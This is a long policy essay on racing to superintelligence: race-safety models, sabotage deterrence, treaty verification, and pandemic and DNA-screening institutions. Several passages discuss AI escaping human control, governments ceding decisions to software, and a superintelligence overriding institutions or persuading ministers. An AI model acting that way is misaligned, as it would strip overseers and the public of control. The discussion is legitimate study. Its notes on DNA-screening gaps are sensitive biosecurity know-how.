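Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and ask what that would require. Superintelligence would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

Preventing retaliation is very difficult. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but Katzke and Futerman doubt it would risk losing a major city to do so. As with catching every plotter, a small failure rate adds up. An attacker with a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 warheads would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. A superintelligence might do better by cutting off the launch orders, which would stop every missile at once, but the attacker could not safely test such a plan.

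Aschenbrenner expects a sudden jump in AI capabilities because AI systems would take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. Software could advance that quickly, but new weapons would still have to be built in factories, which a rival could watch by satellite. A decisive advantage is therefore most plausible if software alone can provide it.

### What specialised military systems already do

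The claim that only AGI can stop a hostile AGI is most convincing when each side has to outthink the other. Many military jobs don't require this. For example, an interceptor has to hit an incoming missile whether a person or an AI chose its target.

Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles. This is narrow pattern recognition, and its worst failures are false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. A general-purpose model might make the same argument, so it could be a useful adviser. But a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, which gives a person a little time to compare the satellite warning with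 radar.

Air defence can leave too little time for a person to decide whether to fire. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and travels at a kilometre a second arrives in 25 seconds. Warships therefore carry guns that can detect, track and fire at missiles automatically. These guns have high autonomy but almost no generality. Automated defences can make fatal mistakes. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two, after classifying it as an anti-radar missile. British investigators blamed several faults, including overly broad classification rules and a probable failure of the jet's identification equipment, both of which engineers could fix without AGI.

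Logistics needs more planning, but specialised software has long been good at it. During the 1991 Gulf War, American planners used a program called DART to schedule the transport of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. It produced plans in hours that had taken weeks. Once planning is that fast, the main limits are ships, aircraft and ports.

Broader AI would help more with intelligence analysis, responding to new enemy tactics, and cyber defence, where general-purpose models already find flaws that specialised tools miss. A country might well need models about as good as its rival's for this work, which is a reason not to fall far behind. But people can direct such models, and the country doesn't have to be the first to build superintelligence. There is also no hostile AGI to defend against until somebody builds one, so the defensive claim supports racing only if a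 rival will build AGI regardless.

### How racing teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how such a race affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

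A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. Now one team cuts its safety by one percentage point:

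- Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning safely is worth 1 more than losing, so it gains about 0.01.
- In the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now one point higher. This costs it 0.005.

The cut is worthwhile, so the other team makes one too. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because it is more likely to end in disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain and loss from another one-point cut are both 0.005, so both teams stop. They have created a 50% chance of disaster, and each still has only a 50% chance of winning.

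With *n* teams, this balance occurs at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Halving the enmity in the example therefore removes the risk entirely.

A team that learns its capability is low has more reason to take risks. If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is D/e, where D is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 40%. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 20%, which gives it an expected value of less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try to overtake it.

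The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this case, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. If skill matters three times as much (µ = 3), the risks for two bitter rivals fall to 0%, 15% and 30%. But when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

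The model partly supports the case for a large lead, since a leader who is further ahead can choose a higher safety level without being overtaken. But a policy that widens the lead can also increase enmity. If chip export restrictions raised the lead (D) from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 40% to 30%.

The finding that information is dangerous doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because the teams in this model can't make agreements. Learning that a rival is close behind encourages a team to cut corners, but if the teams had agreed to stop, inspections could show each that the other had done so. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust. The model leaves out theft, sabotage and war as well, so its percentages are only illustrative.

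### Using a lead to make AI safe

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that time for safety at the critical moment. The lead would have to be long if safety research were slow, since at Binder's rate of progress a one-year pause would reduce a 20% risk only to 18%. Bostrom expects a burst of progress around AGI, which would make a short lead more valuable.

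Other countries can also erase the lead through theft. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union. Copying a trained model could let a rival catch up at little cost. Strict secrecy would make theft harder, but it might drive away researchers and concentrate the project in a few places that an enemy could attack.

They add that if AI did provide a sudden, decisive advantage, losing control of it would be more likely and more harmful. A system that improves very quickly leaves little time to test whether old safety methods still work, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army.

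Aguirre's *Control Inversion* goes further and disputes that the winner would be in charge at all. He says people control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people could not do this with a superintelligence, because they would be opposing something faster and better at strategy. A tool gives its user power, but the newsletter Import AI quotes his prediction that more autonomous AI will "more and more absorb power".

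Military competition could lead governments to give up control gradually. Human approval slows software down, so a cabinet that insists on approving each step may lose to a country that doesn't. Ministers might therefore hand one decision after another to the software, until they were approving plans they had no time to understand.

Present evidence cannot establish Aguirre's conclusion that control is essentially unattainable. A superintelligence might remain cooperative, and narrower systems might help people supervise it. But advocates of racing need good reason to expect that a rushed project would achieve control, not just the possibility of control.

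The danger of dictatorship remains even if the superintelligence obeys its controllers. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army, as well as over other countries. That would make a coup far easier. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want democracies to win the race because democracies limit their leaders' power, but those limits might no longer hold once a democracy had won.

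### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that expects to lose the race might attack before it ends. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival close to dominance could use cyberattacks to ruin the rival's training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, neither government would try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks, and contrast MAIM with proposals to seize a strategic monopoly through superintelligence.

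Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) instead requires it to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. If the decisive advance is a better algorithm running in an existing data centre, the government may notice it too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that the threats deterrence relies on could escalate into war. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only credible threat left. Better software security, which makes models harder to steal, could therefore make the standoff more dangerous.

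Katzke and Futerman identify three ways a racing country might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be little reason to race them. It might hide its progress, but large data centres and their power supplies are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might think they could still win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

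History suggests that a preventive attack is less certain than this reasoning implies. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided not to, for fear of a wider war. A race could also lead to war without a preventive attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most cutting-edge chips are made, more likely to become a war.

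### Could rivals agree to stop?

Advocates of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their example gives one country these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
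| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back has an expected payoff of 10p and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9. A country therefore needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back, and imperfect verification could easily provide that confidence.

The result depends on the low value assigned to racing while the rival holds back, so the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous victory would be. Katzke and Futerman set this value at 2 because the winner would face war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. If a government set it at 9.5, it would need to be 67% confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it set the value at 12, it would race even if it were certain that the rival would not.

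In a second example from the same paper, the United States puts its own survival before humanity's. It believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it. Racing therefore looks safer for the United States. But if the Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would reduce the risk to humanity from 10% to 2%.

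Aschenbrenner replies that an agreement would be unstable because a country could break it and gain a decisive lead before anyone responded. Whether he is right depends on how well countries could verify each other's compliance. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous, visible data centres that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder. A more immediate difficulty is that private companies already train their most general models in huge commercial data centres, so inspectors would have to examine what the computers were doing as well as count them.

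Governments might still decide that an agreement is worth the trouble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), to which Aguirre contributed, uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

RAND takes a position between racing and stopping. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 473* that RAND proposes the United States spend money now to preserve its "Freedom of Action", because nobody knows which path to superintelligence will prove best. This is sensible, as long as the spending doesn't look to rivals like a bid for dominance. Investing in security, testing and ways to slow down would keep options open with less risk of provoking rivals.

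### Government positions in late 2026

American policy statements have become harder to interpret, because an official who promises to promote "super intelligence" may now be talking about an ordinary chatbot. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, notes that the term already meant intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump intended that meaning.

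In September, Trump nevertheless told the United Nations that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Days later, he rejected calls for "brakes" and said he would rather not cooperate with China because the United States was leading by a lot, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping had just urged AI safeguards at a White House summit. The two leaders did agree there to open a line of communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

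By November Trump's tone had changed. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said the two would establish "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement limits only autonomy, so both countries could keep racing to build superintelligence, provided that a person approved each major operation.

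China's official language on AI risk has grown stronger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. It also says that military AI leaves less time for decisions and that a software error could escalate a conflict. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view.

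Qing Yuan blames export controls for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on military AI, while Bessent defends tight limits on the chips China can buy. The essay proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public-health monitoring and disaster relief. Narrow AI is already useful in these fields, so the two countries could cooperate there without sharing their most general models. Such projects might build trust, but they would not limit the race, and the essay does not call for slower development.

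Some people building AI also want governments to intervene. Clark reports that about 1,337 AI company employees have asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic has called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and that Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models.

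On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The checks and disclosures could give rival governments some of the evidence they would need to trust one another, if the United States and China agreed to them.

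## When institutions, not capability, are what is missing

Several of the defences described so far lack money, authority or agreement more than they lack knowledge. Budget decisions delayed the NEO Surveyor telescope, and New START expired even though satellites could still have counted missiles. If this is the usual pattern, a more intelligent AI would add little, because governments already leave good tools unused. Pandemic defence provides three recent tests of this idea.

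### The cancelled vaccine projects

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. Manufacturers can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions, so the technology suits a fast response.

On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began closing down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for funding defences against pandemics and biological attacks. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, according to HHS (2025). The department terminated some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others, and turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. It let a few late-stage contracts finish but ruled out new mRNA projects.

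Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. Roll Call's *HHS phases out mRNA vaccine trials for COVID-19, bird flu* (2025) cites research that found the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines more than 90% effective at preventing serious illness or death. Kennedy is partly right about mild infections, because protection against them fades within months, but preventing deaths matters far more in a catastrophe.

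Moderna also lost its funding for a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu. CBS News' *RFK Jr. halts $500 million for mRNA vaccine research* lists this award among the August cancellations, but Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that HHS had already ended it in May. Particle.news' *HHS Under Kennedy Pulls Back From mRNA, Winding Down 22 BARDA Projects* values the award at $766 million.

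The two sums together come to less than $4 per American, so the country could easily have afforded the work. No technical failure forced the decision. A better designer might have produced a vaccine that stopped infection as well as severe illness, which would have answered Kennedy's stated objection, but somebody would still have had to pay for the trials. Some federal work on the technology could continue at the National Institutes of Health and the health research agency ARPA-H.

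### The missing annex

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, in return, get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies developed from this material.

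Negotiators have been working on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex since July 2025. A meeting in September 2026 ended without consensus on which pathogens to cover or which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another round in November, governments recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, two years after they adopted the agreement (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

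Poorer countries have good reason to bargain hard. Even after the fastest vaccine rollout in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate protection against Covid. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, describes a proposal from African governments under which countries or regions would keep control of their pathogen materials and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before using them. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged negotiators to accept a workable system and improve it later.

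A better vaccine might not produce a deal. Suppose a country gives up bargaining power it values at 10 by sharing a sample, in return for a promise of vaccine doses it values at 25. Sharing is worthwhile only if the country thinks the doses have more than a 40% chance of arriving. The country would value a more effective vaccine at more than 25, but rich governments would also be more tempted to keep it for themselves.

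Technical progress could even make agreement harder. If a company can work from a sequence in a public database, it has less need of a sample from the country where the outbreak began, and that country has less to bargain with. Pakistan's delegation argued that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access, but a manufacturer in a hurry may find a public sequence good enough.

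### The rules on DNA orders

Companies have had software for screening DNA orders since the mid-2000s. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the government's first guidance, in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that met baseline standards. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

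The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy does not cover private buyers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

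Biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with reservations. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Stanford's Drew Endy calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also warned that NIST has much to do in little time, with no guarantee of funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules exempt benchtop machines already in use.

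Other governments have moved at different speeds. The table combines the American position with information from Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*:

| Jurisdiction | Screening rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | Mandatory | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| United States, all other buyers | Mandatory under two bills | Both bills still before Congress |
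| European Union | Mandatory, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | In place since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Mandatory under a gene technology bill | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
| China | No national rule | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic DNA have publicly identifiable screening, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026), though the true share is probably higher because others may screen without advertising it. Cost does not explain the slow adoption. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that free tools have left suppliers with no credible claim that screening sequences is too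 expensive. Checking that a customer is legitimate used to be the costly part, but in one study AI assistance cut that cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer.

Suppliers have little incentive to screen DNA orders because they pay for the screening while the whole world benefits. Even a small cost puts them at a disadvantage against competitors that don't screen. Many companies would prefer a law that bound everyone. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for such a law in a letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

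A test cited by Zakaria and colleagues fits the institutional explanation less well. A fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza genome, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. IFP says that specialists hotly debated the method but that unpublished studies support the general finding. Those 12 suppliers had chosen to screen orders and still failed, so better tools would help. But software that detects a pattern across several suppliers needs their order records, and competitors are unlikely to pool those unless a government requires it.

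In IFP's model, screening gives almost no protection at low coverage, improves rapidly above 50–60%, and becomes a substantial barrier at about 80%. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and an attacker tries three at random. The chance that at least one doesn't screen is 49% (1 − 0.8³). If the first flagged order prompts an investigation, the attacker has to succeed on the first attempt, and the chance falls to 20%. These odds hold only while attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, so IFP advises against publishing a list of those that do. The new American policy calls for such a list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers need the list to know where they may buy, and no improvement in software will remove the conflict between that need and keeping attackers uninformed.

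### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain such delays in general terms by distinguishing between inventing an AI method, building a product with it and adopting that product. A laboratory can invent a method suddenly, but organisations still have to test the product, retrain staff and change their routines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades, however fast the methods improve.

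They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alerts. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a program meant to give early warning can't rely on. A more capable AI might avoid this particular error, but a sensible hospital would still test it first.

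Adoption can be much faster than this. The US National Hurricane Center began using WeatherNext Cyclones in 2025, and Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 software flaws in three weeks. In both cases, a single organisation could decide to use the tool and soon see whether it worked. NET-VISA, which finds explosions in seismic data, took 16 years to become the starting point for analysts' work at an organisation that answers to many governments. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for defences that need many parties' approval or long trials, as vaccines do. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against attackers, because they don't need a regulator's approval.

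### Richer societies and safety

Economic growth might make more money available for protection. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people get richer, they become more willing to give up consumption for safety, because an extra purchase means less to them and they have a better life to lose. In their model, the yearly risk of catastrophe can first rise with technology and then fall as society spends more on protection.

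An example shows how strong this effect can be. Measure consumption, c, in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living, and let the value of a year be

1 − 1/c

When consumption c is 2, a year is worth 0.5, and giving up 1% of consumption loses about 1% of that value. When c is 4, a year is worth 0.75, and giving up 1% loses a third of 1%. If two societies at these levels expect the future to last equally long, the richer one will give up 1% of its consumption for a reduction in risk a third as large as the poorer one would require.

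A society that stopped growing at c = 2 wouldn't see this increase in willingness to pay. But it would accept the same protective projects as the richer society if it improved its defensive tools until each 1% bought three times as much safety. In this example, then, safety can keep rising without growth, as long as research on defence continues and the remaining dangers don't grow faster than the tools improve. Paying for that research might be harder in a stagnant economy, where money for laboratories has to come out of somebody's existing income.

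The model also assumes that society chooses its safety spending well. The United States cancelled the mRNA projects despite being one of the richest countries in history. A government that pays for pandemic defence also protects foreigners, who don't vote in its elections, so even a rich country may spend less than the benefit to humanity would justify.

### Can capability get round politics?

Better technology can sometimes make an agreement unnecessary. If one country finds a dangerous asteroid, every country benefits, so a survey cheap enough for a single government or philanthropist to fund needs no treaty. Air filters can also spread without a treaty, because a school that buys them protects its own pupils. Making DNA screening cheaper reduces resistance to a rule requiring it, but the rule is still needed because an attacker has to find only one careless supplier.

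AI might also help governments bargain. A general-purpose model could search thousands of possible terms for a package that every side prefers to no deal. For the pandemic annex, narrower software could track each sample from the country that supplied it to the finished vaccine. Pakistan's delegation said countries would share quickly and confidently "when they can see what comes back". If companies opened their records, tracking could therefore persuade a cautious government that the chance of receiving its doses was above the 40% needed in the earlier example, but it could not make a rich government hand over doses during an emergency.

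A superintelligence might go further and override the institutions, by producing vaccines that a government had refused to fund or by forcing every supplier to screen. Whoever controlled it would hold powers that no voters or treaty had granted, and those powers would carry much the same dangers as a global police force. Kennedy answers to a president and to Congress, and a later administration can restart the projects he stopped, but people might have no comparable way to reverse an AI's mistake. Persuasion carries a similar risk, because an AI that could talk any minister into a wise policy could also talk them into a foolish one. The objection doesn't apply to cheaper filters or tests, because people can still refuse them.

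The best evidence on how far capability can ease political limits comes from technologies whose costs fell sharply. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and installation soared even though governments had agreed on no binding limits to each country's emissions, which supports the optimists about technology. But the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, and the CASPER sewage network still covers only 4% of Americans. Software for screening orders became free, and most suppliers still don't visibly use it. The buyer of a solar panel gets cheap electricity, whereas a city that monitors its sewage or a company that screens its orders mainly protects other people.

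The falling cost of customer checks will provide another test. If suppliers that sell only to private buyers start screening before any law requires it, cheaper tools will have led them to do what two decades of voluntary guidance did not. If screening spreads only among suppliers that want federally funded customers, the rule will be the main reason.

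## Building defensive tools first

Even when governments can't agree to ban a dangerous technology, they may be able to influence what people invent first. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, a country that already has a vaccine against an engineered virus is much safer than one that starts developing a vaccine after somebody releases the virus.

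### From Bostrom to d/acc

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He thought people probably could not prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but they could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biology, he wanted to speed up the development of vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

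Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. An early superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first self-replicating nanotechnology weapons and the defences against them, whereas early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People can therefore agree to build protective technologies first and still disagree about whether to rely on narrow or general AI. Bostrom counted superintelligence as a protection, though a dangerous one, while Ord estimates that unaligned AI is the largest danger.

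*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It suggests delaying or halting technologies that increase risk, and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives examples of each kind. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, like the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm, like seat belts in cars. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, like solar panels that replace coal.

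Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added the political condition that defences should work without assuming that good people are in charge (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He rejects Bostrom's freedom tag because the central authority is often a source of danger itself. Buterin calls his philosophy "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised acceleration. In late 2023, he published a reply to a techno-optimist manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023).

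Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Most people rely on air filters, and a software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink. AI plays only a small part, such as when one person's AI assistant recommends restaurants with cleaner air.

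Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that AGI might arrive within three years and superintelligence three years after that, leaving too little time to build the defensive tools. In 2025 he therefore added two ways to slow dangerous AI: legal liability and an emergency reduction in computing power.

| Source | Speed up | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| *Existential Risks* | Vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors, surveillance and superintelligence | Biological weapons, and nanotechnology weapons until defences exist |
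| Sandbrink and colleagues | Safety, defensive and substitute technologies | Technologies that increase risk |
| Buterin | Defences that don't depend on central control | In an emergency, 90–99% of the world's computing power for one or two years |

### AI tools for judgement and coordination

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply the same approach to AI software. They want to speed up the development of tools that improve people's judgement, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, and tools that help rivals cooperate, for example by negotiating agreements or verifying treaties. They also want tools against particular risks, including software that detects pathogens, protects computers or automates research on AI safety.

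They describe four main ways to speed up the development and use of such tools. Suppose a foundation wanted diplomats to have a good AI negotiating assistant sooner. It could collect records of past negotiations and design a test that scores the resulting deals, because developers can train models quickly on anything that software can score. It could build "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model look up documents and keep track of offers. It could persuade an AI company to use more computing power on the task. Or it could encourage adoption by making the assistant easy to use and helping diplomats learn when to trust it.

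Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies will build the most profitable tools anyway, so outside help might bring those forward by only a few weeks or months. They argue that even this could matter, because it might put a protection in place before the danger it guards against. Suppose better DNA screening is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before to a year after an AI model that can help design dangerous viruses. Speeding up the screening by three months would have a 1-in-8 chance (3 months out of 24) of making it arrive first instead of second. In another 3 in 8 cases, it would still arrive second, but three months less late, and in the remaining half it would have arrived first anyway.

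The benefit is smaller if suppliers take years to install the new software. But a foundation can start this work without anyone else's agreement, which is an advantage over a ban. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be doing it.

They also warn that coordination tools can do harm. A small group could use them to take and keep power. Software that makes promises unbreakable would make threats unbreakable too, and could permanently commit humanity to a bad decision.

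Many of these tools rest on general-purpose models. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* that they had fine-tuned a language model to write statements a divided group could support. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The system performed a single task, but it needed a broad model because people can disagree about any subject. The result is only modest evidence that AI could help with diplomacy, since the participants were not governments bargaining over their own security.

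Building defensive tools first therefore doesn't mean building only narrow AI. Tools for forecasting and negotiation need general capabilities, but people can still make the decisions. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's plan even relies on general AI continuing to improve, because much of the preparation is meant to have tools ready as soon as the underlying models are good enough.

### Designs that leave something out

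Aguirre would keep AI systems as tools partly by limiting computing to 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The training limit is ten times the threshold at which the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. Developers of systems that combined high autonomy, generality and capability would also be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Systems that lacked one of the three would face lighter rules.

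In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable AI in place of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Governments would pay for secure chips, software mathematically proven to be secure, and proofs that an AI's off switch works. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but proving them for a large AI system is much harder.

Aguirre and Buterin disagree about who should have the tools. Buterin favours open-source technology because it spreads power. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models, because anyone who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards. Each is right about different tools, since publishing the design of an air filter is fairly safe but publishing a model that can design viruses is not.

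Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and several colleagues proposed a different design in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would be general but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. To estimate whether an action was dangerous, it would average over the theories:

P(harm) = sum over all theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory)

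Bengio and his colleagues want to use Scientist AI to help with research and to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and implies that an action has a 0.1% risk of causing harm, while a rival theory has a 10% chance of being right and implies a 40% risk. The overall risk is about 4.1%, so a safety program that blocked any action with a risk above 1% would block this one, even though the more likely theory implies that it is safe.

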